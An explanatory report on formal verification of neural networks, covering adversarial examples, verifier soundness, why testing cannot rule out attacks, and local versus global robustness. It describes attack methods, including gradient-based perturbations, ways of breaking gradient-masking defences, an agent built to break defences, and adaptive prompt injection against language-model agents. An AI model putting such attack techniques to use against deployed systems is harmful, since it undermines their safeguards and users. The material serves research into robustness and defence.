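# Verifying neural networks over all inputs: the case made by adversarial examples

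## Adversarial examples and what a network verifier proves

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove statements about a trained neural network for every input in a stated set, usually an infinite one. Its methods come from program verification, where researchers prove that software meets its specification. Most neural networks have no full specification. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) points out that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in an image, and that people train networks for such tasks because they cannot write the definition down. Researchers therefore prove narrower statements. The most studied is robustness, which requires that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer.

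### Networks, scores and labels

A feed-forward network is a function that passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, the list has 784 numbers. Each layer multiplies its input vector z by a matrix of *weights* W, adds a vector of *biases* b, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, giving σ(Wz + b). Training sets W and b from data. They stay fixed after training, so anyone who has them can write out the network in full as an ordinary mathematical function.

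A common choice for σ is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The network's *hidden units* are the places between input and output where it applies σ. A classification network has one output per class, called the *score* of that class. Its *label* for an input is the class with the highest score.

The explanation below uses a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The score for class A is h₁, and the score for class B is 2h₂. On the input (0.3, 0.4), the hidden units are 0.7 and 0, so A scores 0.7, B scores 0, and the network labels the input A.

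### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input made by slightly changing one that a network handles correctly, so that the network gives a wrong answer. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits them with the first empirical observation of adversarial examples. They treated the search as an optimisation problem of finding the smallest change r to an image x for which the network gives x + r a chosen wrong label and every pixel stays in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate numerical method, which succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They also altered randomly chosen photographs, all of which the image classifier AlexNet had labelled correctly, until AlexNet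 labelled each of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065.

Their experiments on handwritten digits illustrate how specific these changes are. One small network mislabelled only 1.64% of the test digits, but alterations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values from 0 to 1) made it mislabel every digit in its training set. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, made it mislabel none of them.

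Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a method that needs much less computation. For each pixel, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction. Their best-known example is a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" before the change and "gibbon" after it, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) records. They used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers.

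Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed an explanation for why such small changes can fool a network. In a weighted sum of n inputs, where the weights have average size m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by εmn. With 100,000 inputs, ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, the sum increases by 7, although no single input has changed noticeably. They argued that networks built from ReLU and similar functions behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

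The recipe limits the change to each pixel separately, so it fits the *maximum norm*, which defines the distance between two inputs as the largest difference in any one coordinate. The inputs within distance ε of a point x form a box, in which each coordinate can differ from its value in x by up to ε, independently of the others. Around (0.3, 0.4), the box of radius 0.2 is the square where x₁ runs from 0.1 to 0.5 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6. If each pixel of a 784-pixel image can only stay the same or move one grey level up or down, the box holds 3⁷⁸⁴ images, roughly 10³⁷⁴, which is too many to check one by one.

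### The verification problem

A *property* is a statement of the form "for every input in this set, the output satisfies this condition". A verification problem therefore consists of an input condition, a network and an output condition. For robustness around one chosen image, the input condition describes the box, and the output condition requires the correct class to score higher than every other class. The maximum norm is popular here because it turns the input condition into linear inequalities (Liu, Strong and colleagues, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, 2019).

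The same form can also express properties that are not tied to a chosen input. Albarghouthi's example is a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which should advise a right turn whenever an intruder approaches from the left. Global robustness concerns every pair of nearby inputs, so stating it requires two runs of the network in one statement.

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a property or to find a *counterexample*, an input that meets the input condition and breaks the output condition. The usual method is to work from the negation. The verifier takes the input condition, the equations of the network and the opposite of the output condition, and looks for an input that satisfies all of them together. For the toy network and the box of radius 0.2, it looks for a solution of

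0.1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5, 0.2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.6, score of B ≥ score of A,

where the network's equations tie the scores to x₁ and x₂. If a solution exists, the constraints are *satisfiable* and the solution is a counterexample. If none exists, they are *unsatisfiable*, and the property holds for every input in the box. Newcomers often trip over this: "unsatisfiable" is the good outcome, and it means proved. With more than two classes the negated condition becomes a chain of alternatives, since it is enough for any one wrong class to match or beat the right one.

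The field's common file format, VNN-LIB, follows the same convention. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a simple query that consists of bounds on ten inputs followed by a single output condition, Y0 ≤ Y1. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers of this annual competition for verifiers also read each specification as describing a counterexample.

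### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier can return three results: proved, counterexample or unknown. It returns "unknown" when it runs out of time, and many verifiers also return it because they approximate to save computation. One of the simplest approximations is interval arithmetic, which *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) presents as the "Box" domain. Interval arithmetic computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer, and ignores how the units depend on one another. If the lower bound on A's score exceeds the upper bound on B's, the network is certain to output label A. For boxes around (0.3, 0.4), interval arithmetic gives the following results on the toy network.

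| Radius of box | Computed range of A | Computed range of B | Answer from intervals | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0 to 0.2 | proved | label A throughout |
| 0.2 | 0.3 to 1.1 | 0 to 0.6 | unknown | label A throughout |
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 1.3 | 0 to 1.0 | unknown | (0.6, 0.1) gets label B |

At radius 0.2 the property is true, but the method fails to prove it because the ranges of A and B overlap. A's minimum and B's maximum occur at different inputs. A is 0.3 only at (0.1, 0.2), where B is 0, and B is 0.6 only at (0.5, 0.2), where A is 0.7. Splitting the box into two cases proves the property. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, B is 0 and A is at least 0.3. Where x₁ > x₂, A exceeds B by 3x₂ − x₁, which is at least 3 × 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1.

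A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or finds a counterexample to every property it accepts as input. Interval arithmetic alone is sound because the true scores always lie inside the computed ranges, but it is incomplete, as the second row of the table shows.

DLV is a verifier whose soundness is in doubt. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) presented it in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* as a tool that searches the surroundings of an image for misclassifications. It scaled to large image classifiers partly by relying on assumptions. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot single out the assumption that only some of the hidden units matter for each input. DLV could miss an adversarial example that depends on one of the ignored units, and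 it would then report a false property as proved.

Descriptions of DLV also show how loosely "sound" and "complete" are used. DLV searches in small steps and checks the label at the end points of each step. This is enough only if, whenever the end points share a label, every point between them has that label too. Huang and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for images made of discrete pixels, and call their method sound in general and complete under the assumption. Liu and colleagues describe the original tool as always complete, and sound under the assumption.

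Other disagreements, about the meaning of soundness, are milder. *FAME* (2026) describes soundness as the absence of false positives, while the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes it as the absence of false negatives. These mean the same thing because a "positive" is a certificate in *FAME* and an alarm in the survey. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound verifier's counterexamples to be genuine.

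Definitions of "complete" vary further. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), it means that the verifier recognises every true property as true. Liu and colleagues start with that definition but later also require that the verifier never return "unknown" or report a violation that does not exist. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems* requires a proof or a counterexample in finite time, which is closest to the definition above. From here on, this report uses both words only as defined with the toy network.

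In practice, an unsound answer does far more damage than an incomplete one, and the scoring at VNN-COMP reflects this. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must support it with a counterexample, which the organisers can check by running the network on it. A claimed proof is harder to check. *SoundnessBench* (2024) notes that a verifier with a sound design may still contain programming errors, which are difficult to detect when no counterexample to the property is known.

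### The first verifier

Researchers were verifying neural networks before adversarial examples were discovered in deep image classifiers in 2013. Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, presented what was, to their knowledge, the first formal verification of a machine-learning system of this kind. Their concern was industrial safety. Their example network predicted the position of a robot arm's tip along one axis from the arm's six joint angles. It had one hidden layer of three units, which used a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU.

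In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella used this system to check that a network's predicted position stays between two fixed limits for every combination of joint angles in the input domain. They enclosed the S-shaped curve in a staircase of boxes and passed the resulting constraints to an existing solver. If the solver found no violation, the real network also stayed within the limits. If it found one, they tried it on the real network, and if it turned out to be an artefact of the boxes, they made the boxes smaller and started again. Goodfellow and Papernot later described the system as showing that a network's label stays constant in a neighbourhood, which is a different property.

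Kuper (2016), in *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"*, found the property that outputs stay within limits rather dull, since a designer can simply clip them. That is a fair objection to the choice of property, but clipping can't prevent a wrong label, because a wrong label is always one of the permitted outputs.

All 141 training examples had positions between −0.35 and 0.35 metres. The network's estimated error on unseen inputs was 0.024 metres, which Pulina and Tacchella considered very satisfactory for applications. But their verifier found joint angles for which the network predicted a position below −0.55 or above 0.55 metres, at least 0.2 metres outside the intended range. The tightest limits it could prove were ±0.575 metres, about 64% wider than the designers wanted.

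## Why testing on natural data cannot rule out adversarial examples

In their 2017 essay, Goodfellow and Papernot gave a general reason why a network can do well on tests, as the robot-arm network did, and still fail. They distinguish *testing* a system, which means running it under several conditions and watching for defects, from *verifying* it, which means producing a compelling argument that it will not misbehave under a very broad range of conditions. The engineer also has to decide which inputs matter. *Natural inputs* come from the same source as the training and test data, while *anomalous inputs*, such as crafted, corrupted or meaningless images, would almost never come from that source.

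| | Natural inputs only | Arbitrary inputs, including anomalous ones |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measure accuracy on a held-out test set | Attack the network and measure its accuracy on the results |
| Verification | Use statistical learning theory to bound the error rate on new data from the same source | Prove a property for every input in a stated set |

Machine-learning practitioners have traditionally relied on held-out test sets. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees, but they are often so conservative that engineers do not use them. Other kinds of software also neglect strange inputs. Compilers, for example, have undefined behaviour on some inputs.

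### The argument for proof

Goodfellow and Papernot point out that if a tester finds n inputs on which a network fails, the tester knows only that at least n inputs cause failure. The untried inputs may contain no further failures or many. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, whom they quote, made the same point about ordinary software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

A security guarantee must instead set an upper bound n on the number of inputs that cause failure. For robustness around a single image, n has to be zero, because an attacker needs only one adversarial example.

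The remaining premise is that the attacker can submit inputs that the tester never tried. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018), the published version of the argument, traces the difficulty to researchers' usual assumption that the inputs a network receives in use are drawn independently from the same probability distribution as its training data. This assumption has helped researchers design good algorithms, but it excludes anyone who chooses inputs deliberately.

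If these premises hold, a security guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody has tried, including some that no data set contains. The further conclusion, that the guarantee requires a formal proof about the network, is less well supported. Goodfellow and Papernot predict that such a guarantee "will almost certainly be grounded in formal verification", but a system can also remain safe despite its network's mistakes. The 2018 article gives the example of a car that misreads an altered stop sign. The car could detect the error with a map of known stop signs. The argument for verifying the network is strongest when the system has no other safeguard against the network's mistakes.

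### What a clean test establishes

Random sampling gives a statistical upper bound on a network's failure rate, which qualifies the claim that testing gives only a lower bound. Suppose a tester draws 10,000 natural inputs independently and the network gets every one right. If its true failure rate on inputs from that source were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0003. A network with a failure rate above 0.03% would therefore pass less than one time in twenty, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that.

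If n random samples produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. For 1.5 million simulated aircraft encounters, the scale of one test of a collision-avoidance system, the limit would be two in a million if none went wrong.

The limit applies only to the source the tester sampled. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot mention that a network may work badly simply because someone switches cameras. The limit also no longer holds if the developers used the same 10,000 inputs to tune the network.

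Testing on natural data gives no guarantee about how a network performs against an attacker. Let P be the distribution of natural inputs and F the set of inputs that the network gets wrong. The test puts a limit on P(F), the probability that a natural input falls in F. This probability weights each failing input by how often it occurs naturally, so inputs that never occur naturally do not affect it. An attacker, however, chooses inputs rather than drawing them from P. If F contains even one input that the attacker can find and submit, the attacker can make the network fail every time by submitting it repeatedly.

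### Rare in the data, close to every image

The clean test does not limit an attacker's success rate, even when the attacker can make only small changes. Let F_ε be the set of natural inputs that have a member of F within distance ε. Assuming that the small change preserves the correct label, which some critics dispute, the attacker's best possible success rate is P(F_ε). The clean test limits only P(F), which can be 0 even when P(F_ε) is 1.

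Szegedy and colleagues proposed that failing inputs have extremely low probability yet lie near virtually every test case, much as the rational numbers lie among the real numbers. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) uses this comparison to construct a classifier that is meant to tell positive numbers from negative ones, but is right on irrational numbers and wrong on rational ones. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so P(F) is 0 and a random test finds no errors. But every number has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it, so P(F_ε) is 1 for every ε > 0.

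The same paper raises a fair question about what mechanism would create such pockets of error in a real network. A ReLU network cannot copy the example exactly. Its scores vary continuously, so if a wrong class strictly outscores the right one at some point, the network is also wrong in a small region around that point.

A more realistic mechanism is the weighted sum described by Goodfellow and colleagues, in which 100,000 changes of 0.007, all pushing the sum in the same direction, shift it by 7. Suppose every weight is exactly 0.01 or −0.01, and the sum for some image is 0.7 above the threshold between two labels. A shift of 7 toward the threshold is then ten times as large as the shift needed to reach it.

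If a tester instead moves each input up or down by 0.007, independently and with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sums of independent random terms, the chance of a harmful shift of 0.7 or more is below 10⁻²¹⁷. No feasible amount of random sampling around the image would find a failure, even though there is one within distance 0.007.

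Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It mislabelled 1.6% of the natural digits and 99% of the digits they altered with ε = 0.25, a large change that still leaves the digits easy for people to read. To try to make a neural network robust, they also trained one on digits with each pixel randomly moved up or down by ε. Their fast attack still fooled it on 86.2% of digits, hardly better than the 89.4% for a network without such training. Training on attacked digits, called *adversarial training*, reduced the figure to 17.9%.

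The rarity of failing inputs does not protect a network from attackers, because they can search for those inputs deliberately. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute which way to change each pixel to cause an error. Attackers without the weights can send the network queries, train a substitute on its outputs and attack the substitute, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on another. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot report that attacks without access to the weights have worked against proprietary models, including ones offered through Google's and Amazon's online services.

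### An attack is still a test

The natural response is to attack the network before anyone else does. This is a great improvement on a plain test set, because the tester searches the neighbourhood of each sampled image as well as checking the image itself. Each adversarial example found adds to a lower bound on P(F_ε). But a search that finds nothing may have missed an adversarial example, so getting an upper bound requires a verifier to prove that the neighbourhood contains none.

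For a linear classifier, such as the one that separates 3s from 7s, the fast attack finds the most damaging point in the whole box, so if it fails, no point in the box changes the label. For deeper networks, the attack only approximates the most damaging point. Goodfellow and Papernot warn that a network may resist it and still be fooled by slower attacks based on numerical optimisation. For some small networks, a verifier can find the smallest change that causes an error, and researchers can compare their attacks against that result.

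Goodfellow and Papernot's own essay in one place overstates what testing can show. They had released CleverHans, a software library of standard attacks and defences, so that a researcher's faulty attack code would no longer make a defence look good. They wrote that if a defence keeps high accuracy against a CleverHans attack, "the test conclusively shows that the defense is strong", which by their own argument it can't. The 2018 article corrects this, stating that the test shows that the defence overcomes that standard implementation of the attack, and that such testing is no substitute for rigorous verification.

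### Defences that passed and then fell

The best-documented case came a few months before that article. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their designers had tested them against strong attacks of the day and claimed they were robust even against an attacker with full access to the network.

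Most of those attacks follow the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the network's error changes as each pixel changes. The attacker takes a small step that increases the error, recomputes the gradient and repeats, sometimes thousands of times. If a defender rounds each pixel to the nearest of a few levels before the image enters the network, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero and the attacker has nothing to follow, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

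Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences relied on useless gradients of this general kind, often by accident. To attack defences with steps like rounding, they ran the image through the real defence to get the network's answer, but computed the gradient as if the defensive step had returned its input unchanged. Such steps alter an image only slightly, so the substitute gradient is close enough to guide the attack. When a defence applied random changes to the input, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Other defences ran the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient vanished or exploded, so the team searched over a different set of variables for which it did neither.

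The new attacks stayed within the limits on image changes that each defence's designers had chosen, and they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four were left with 0% accuracy, one with 5%, one with 9%, and one, for handwritten digits, with 55%. Where the designers had combined their idea with adversarial training, these figures are for the idea alone. The two defences without useless gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and the new attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

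A robustness score from attacks can therefore hold up, but nobody could have told the sturdy defence from the broken ones by their original scores. Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a weak attack: a one-step attack succeeds more often than a repeated one, random search finds failures that gradient-based attacks miss, or accuracy stays above zero even when the attack can change the image without limit. These checks expose some bad tests, but passing them proves nothing about future attacks. Athalye and colleagues also left out two defences whose designers offered proofs. Unlike a test score, a sound proof would have covered their new attacks in advance, provided that those attacks stayed within the limits it assumed.

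The 2018 cases were not exceptional. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They observe that breaking a single defence no longer counts as a research contribution, so attack papers tend to break eight to thirteen at once. They also built an AI agent to break defences unaided. Its best version, using models from early 2025, broke 21% of 51 real implementations, though some of these may have been simplified or poorly tuned versions of the published defences.

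### Robustness scores in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since standardised the attacks. The usual test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune, and a public leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks defences by their accuracy against it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many models with good earlier results scored much lower when Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, and that scores remain sensitive to how the tester sets up the attack.

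Using a fixed set of four attacks makes scores comparable, but a defence may stop only those four. The leaderboard also limits image changes to one fixed maximum size, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that testing at a single size can make a failed attack look like real robustness. Repeating the test with larger and larger changes helps distinguish the two, because a working attack should eventually succeed on every image.

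Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) judge in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that even the problem of making models robust to small image changes is largely unsolved, and that many evaluations still lack rigour. They expect the problem to be even harder for language models, since nobody has a formal definition of harmful text or a natural limit on what an attacker may type.

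Evidence is mixed on how well language-model agents resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work that evaluated eight defences and got past all of them with attacks adapted to each one. But *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that simple attacks now mostly fail on recent models, and that even an attack adapted by hand to its scenarios succeeded only 2.1% of the time on GPT-5-mini.

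*AgentDyn* interprets these low rates as a sign that the attacks lag behind the defences and that strong attacks on such models have yet to be found. This seems appropriately cautious. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but think the worst case has barely improved.

Language models also sometimes fail on easy questions when no attacker is involved. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from leading providers on 544 prompts that are simple for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

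Part of that drop would occur even if mistakes were independent, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The figures also don't estimate how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one model in a trial panel had got it wrong. They do show that one correct answer is weak evidence about the next, even when the next question is nearly the same. The exam is also only a test, so a model with a perfect score could still fail on a fifth variant.

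### When average performance is enough

Most people who use a neural network never face an attacker, and they care about how often it works. Goodfellow and Papernot accept that testing on natural inputs is sufficient for traditional applications of machine learning. Some practitioners have gone further. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but remarked that the subject "looks futuristic". Rando and colleagues discuss a related view that layers of safeguards may be sufficient for language models if they make failures improbable enough.

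This objection is correct for many uses. Average accuracy is the right standard when the inputs come from the source the tester sampled, nobody gains by choosing bad ones, and a single failure does little harm. A photo service that sorts a million pictures a day with a failure rate of 0.03% misfiles 300 of them, and few customers would pay for a proof to prevent that.

When a single failure could do serious harm, the same rate may be intolerable even without an attacker. To establish that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, a tester would need, by the 3/n rule, about three billion independent trials without a failure, all from a source that never changes. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, describe how poorly random testing finds rare failures. Their group at DeepMind studied software agents that, on average,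 navigate 3D mazes as well as people do. Random sampling almost never produced a maze on which an agent usually failed. A deliberate search found such mazes, and some remained just as hard for the agent after the researchers had removed many of the walls. In related work, similar searches took minutes to find failures that random testing would have taken days to find or would have missed.

A search like that is often the sensible next step and is far easier than a proof, but it only adds to the list of known failures. If a system must never fail in a certain way, such as an aircraft system advising a turn towards an intruder, only a proof over all the relevant inputs can establish that it won't.

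The worst case also matters for scientific reasons, even when a classifier's use is harmless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that small changes can reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing, far below the performance of the most uninformed person. Goodfellow and colleagues took such failures as evidence that these classifiers had not learned the concepts behind the labels and had built a "Potemkin village" that works on natural data. A natural test set cannot show whether they were right, because a classifier that had not learned the concepts in this way would still pass.

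When an adversary can choose the inputs, the failure rate on natural data is no longer the relevant measure, however low it is. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot name fraud and malware detection as areas where people have an incentive to make the network fail. The right standard therefore depends on the use as much as on the network. Good average performance is enough for a traffic-sign classifier that sorts holiday photographs, but not for one that decides whether a car brakes when the car has no map of known stop signs to fall back on, because someone who wants to cause harm can print an input for it.

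## Properties that cover one neighbourhood, a region or every input

When researchers verify a network "for all inputs", they mean all inputs in a stated set, and these sets differ enormously in size. A proof about all images close to one photograph covers a vast number of inputs, but only a proof about every possible photograph is sure to cover a new one.

In the formulas below, D is the input domain, such as all images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The expression ‖x − y‖ is the maximum-norm distance between x and y, and label(x) is the label the network assigns to x.

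### Local robustness and conditions over a region

*Local robustness* concerns one chosen input x₀. A network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

for every x in D: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(x₀).

The formula does not include the correct label. A network that gives x₀ and every input around it the same wrong label is locally robust there, so the property is useful only at inputs whose label someone has checked.

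A proof of local robustness covers only one box. For 28 by 28 images, a box of radius 0.1 fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the domain D, about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸, so proofs for a million images would still leave almost all of D uncovered. Volume is a crude measure, because most of D is visual noise. But a new handwritten digit will almost always differ from every collected digit by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel, which puts it outside every box.

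A verifier can also work with a larger region R that someone has described directly:

for every x in R: the output satisfies a stated condition.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives ten such conditions for a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. One of them resembles Albarghouthi's example and requires a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Unlike local robustness, this condition specifies the right answer, so proving that a network satisfies it rules out every adversarial example inside R. Writing such a condition requires knowing the right answer for the whole region, which is feasible when the inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but much harder when they are pixels.

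A property that forbids only one output guarantees less. Two of the ten properties require that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. A network could satisfy both and still switch its advice from a left turn to a right turn after a tiny change in a measured angle.

### Global robustness

Global robustness has no chosen input and compares every pair in D. Its simplest form is

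for every x and y in D: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then label(x) = label(y).

A proof of this property would rule out every adversarial perturbation of size ε or less. Suppose such a perturbation turned a correctly labelled input x into a wrongly labelled input y. If x and y have the same correct label, the network has given them different labels, which violates the property. This holds for any x, including a training image, a photograph that nobody has taken yet or a picture drawn by an attacker.

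Covering the whole domain is not enough by itself, because the guarantee comes from comparing pairs. Consider a property like Pulina and Tacchella's, which sets fixed limits on the output, for the small ReLU network

f(x) = ReLU(1,000,000x − 500,000) − ReLU(1,000,000x − 500,001),

which has one input between 0 and 1. Its output lies between 0 and 1 for every input, and a verifier can prove this over the full domain. Yet the output jumps from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0.5 to 0.500001. If a car braked whenever the output exceeded 0.5, a change of one millionth could decide whether it braked, and the proof about the output range would still be correct.

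### Why close pairs cannot always share a label

No classifier that uses two labels can satisfy the simple form of global robustness on images. The proof doesn't rely on any facts about neural networks. Suppose a classifier labels image X "3" and image Y "7", where both are 28 by 28 images whose pixels have grey levels from 0 to 255. We can turn X into Y by changing one pixel at a time, one grey level per step, until every pixel matches. Each pixel needs at most 255 steps, so the whole change takes at most 784 × 255 = 199,920 steps.

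The walk starts at an image labelled 3 and ends at one labelled 7, so the label must change at some step. The images on either side of that step differ by one grey level in one pixel, a distance of 1/255 (about 0.004) on the scale from 0 to 1. The property therefore fails at ε = 1/255 and at every larger ε. If pixels can take any real value, the steps can be arbitrarily small, and the property fails at every ε above zero.

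The same holds for a perfect classifier, or for a person who had to name a digit for every image. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) point out in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that a network cannot be locally robust everywhere unless it is degenerate, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary between labels.

But the walk does not prove that natural images must have adversarial examples. The label may change halfway along, where the image has the top of a 7 and the bottom of a 3. Such a mixture is far from any natural digit and has no clearly right label. A classifier could be locally robust at every natural digit and still fail the global property on these mixtures.

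The proof also assumes that one can get from any input to any other in small steps. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier methods that avoid the proof's conclusion by using categorical inputs. These methods treat people in different categories as far apart, which splits the domain into separate pieces that can have different labels. The label still cannot change within a piece, so it cannot depend on a continuous input such as income. This approach does not help with images, which have no categorical inputs.

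### Bounding the change in output

Katz and colleagues' version of global robustness compares scores instead of labels. If sᵢ(x) is the score of class i, it requires that

for every x and y in D: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, then |sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(y)| ≤ δ for every class i.

The scores can now change along the walk from a 3 to a 7, as long as no single step changes them much, and the classifier can use all its labels.

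This condition also guarantees that the label stays the same within distance ε of any input x whose top score exceeds every other score by more than 2δ. Within that distance, the top score falls by at most δ and every other score rises by at most δ, so the same class still has the highest score.

In the toy network from the first section, moving both inputs by up to ε changes A's score by at most 2ε and B's by at most 4ε. With ε = 0.1, the gap between the scores can shrink by at most 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. A leads by 0.7 at (0.3, 0.4), so no such move can change the label there. The same is true of every other input in the domain where one class leads by more than 0.6. With ε = 0.2, the limit is 1.2, which is more than A's lead at (0.3, 0.4), so the calculation no longer proves that the label is constant in the box around that point, although it is.

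How much the property is worth depends on δ. If δ is as large as the full range of the scores, every network passes.

To check the property, Katz and colleagues combine two copies of the network, with the same weights but separate inputs x and y, into one larger network. The verifier then searches for two inputs that lie within ε of each other but produce outputs more than δ apart. Any verifier that accepts ordinary networks can in principle process the combined one, but in 2017 they could complete such proofs only for small networks.

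### Requiring agreement only at high confidence

Athavale and colleagues keep the comparison of labels but exempt inputs about which the network is unsure. They measure this with the *softmax* function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 by dividing e to the power sᵢ by the sum of the same expression over all classes. The *confidence* conf(x) is the largest of these numbers. With two classes, a confidence of 0.75 corresponds to a lead of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 in the scores, and 0.99 to a lead of ln 99 ≈ 4.6. Their condition, for a confidence threshold κ, is

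for every x and y in D: if ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > κ, then label(x) = label(y).

This property is the same as local robustness at every input where the network's confidence is above κ, including inputs outside any dataset. Along a path from an image of a 3 to an image of a 7, the confidence must fall to κ or below before the label changes, and it can rise above κ again only some distance after the change.

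Athavale and colleagues joined two copies of each network and passed the result to Marabou, a complete verifier for networks built from linear pieces. Marabou cannot process the exponentials in softmax, so they replaced the exponentials with an approximation made of 35 straight segments. The approximation is very accurate for two classes, but for n classes its error can reach about (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0.17 for three classes and 0.33 for five. To certify a three-class network at confidence κ, they therefore have to run the check at κ − 0.17.

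They used the same two-copy method to test fairness, by comparing people who differ in a sensitive attribute and are otherwise alike. For a three-class network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, they proved that changing only ethnicity could not change the label at confidences above 0.999, and found a case in which it did at 0.969. Because of the approximation, they could not determine whether it could at confidences between these values.

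Their main robustness example is a network that rates loan applicants in the German Credit data as good or bad risks. They found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7 and proved the condition at 0.75 and above. For three other small networks, including one that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam, they report proofs at all confidence values above 0.5.

The condition in these proofs can hold for a trivial reason. Athavale and colleagues warn that if no input in D reaches the threshold, there is nothing to check and the network passes. Their German Credit proofs held even at the largest distance they tried, ε = 1.0. If each input runs from 0 to 1, every pair of applicants is within that distance, so if even one applicant had confidence above 0.75, everyone would have to get the same label. But the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that the network uses both labels.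 With inputs on that scale, the proof would therefore mean only that no applicant gets a confidence above 0.75.

In a two-class network, the predicted class always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so a threshold of exactly 0.5 exempts only ties, and the pixel walk applies again. If all the inputs are continuous and the network breaks ties consistently, it can satisfy the property at this threshold only by giving every input the same label. Anyone with a proof at or near 0.5 should therefore check that the network uses both labels.

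### Adding a "don't know" label

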